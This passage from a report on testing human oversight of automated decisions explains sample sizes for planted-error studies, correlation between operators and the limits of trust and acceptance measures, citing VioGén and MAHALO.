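These figures hold only if every decision provides independent evidence. But careful operators catch more errors than tired ones, so researchers learn less from ten errors shown to one person than from one error shown to each of ten people. If each operator faces m wrong decisions and results from the same person have correlation r, researchers need 1 + (m − 1)r times as many wrong decisions.

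With a correlation of 0.1 and five wrong decisions per operator, the number of wrong decisions needed per display rises from 150 to 210, which takes 42 operators making 100 decisions each. With 25 wrong decisions per operator, it rises to 510, which takes about 21 operators making 500 decisions each. Halving the number of operators more than doubles the total number of decisions per display, from 4,200 to about 10,500. Having each operator use all three displays, in varied order, can reduce these numbers because researchers can then compare each person's results across displays.

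Operators who catch all 20 errors in a test might still miss up to about 14 per cent of such errors in the long run. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than 1 per cent, they would have to catch about 300 errors without missing any. If 5 per cent of the automated decisions are wrong, the test would need about 6,000 decisions.

Developers can first compare several displays in a simulator with many errors, which quickly eliminates poor designs, and then test the best one at a realistic error rate. Alternatively, they can use the airport method of planting errors during normal work. If each of 30 operators sees one planted error per shift, five shifts provide 150 chances to catch one. Planting errors is acceptable only if software prevents every planted decision from taking effect and the planting stops as soon as a real emergency begins.

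### Trust, satisfaction and acceptance

Trust questionnaires need far fewer participants, but they are a poor substitute because a useful explanation should sometimes reduce trust. EASA gives the example of an explanation that warns the user of a malfunction. A general trust score also doesn't show which decisions the operator trusted. Two operators may both give a system 7 out of 10, even though one rejects its wrong decisions and the other rejects decisions at random.

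Acceptance rates have the same weakness. The EDPS reports an audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. Nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the officers exercised any judgment. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. An operator who rejects exactly those 50 has an acceptance rate of 95 per cent, and so does an operator who rejects 50 at random. On average, the second operator would catch only two or three errors and override 47 or 48 correct decisions.

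Westin and colleagues argued after MAHALO that acceptance can even fall because a display works. Satisfaction can be misleading too, since both the doctors reading the chest X-rays and the people judging pictures of meals tended to like displays that left them worse at catching errors.

Operators' opinions are still worth collecting because they can explain a test result. If operators miss errors that the screen clearly showed, interviews may reveal that the text was too small, that they had stopped reading it after the first hour, or that they saw the problem but didn't think they were allowed to intervene. Each problem needs a different fix, and the developer then has to plant errors again to check whether the fix worked.
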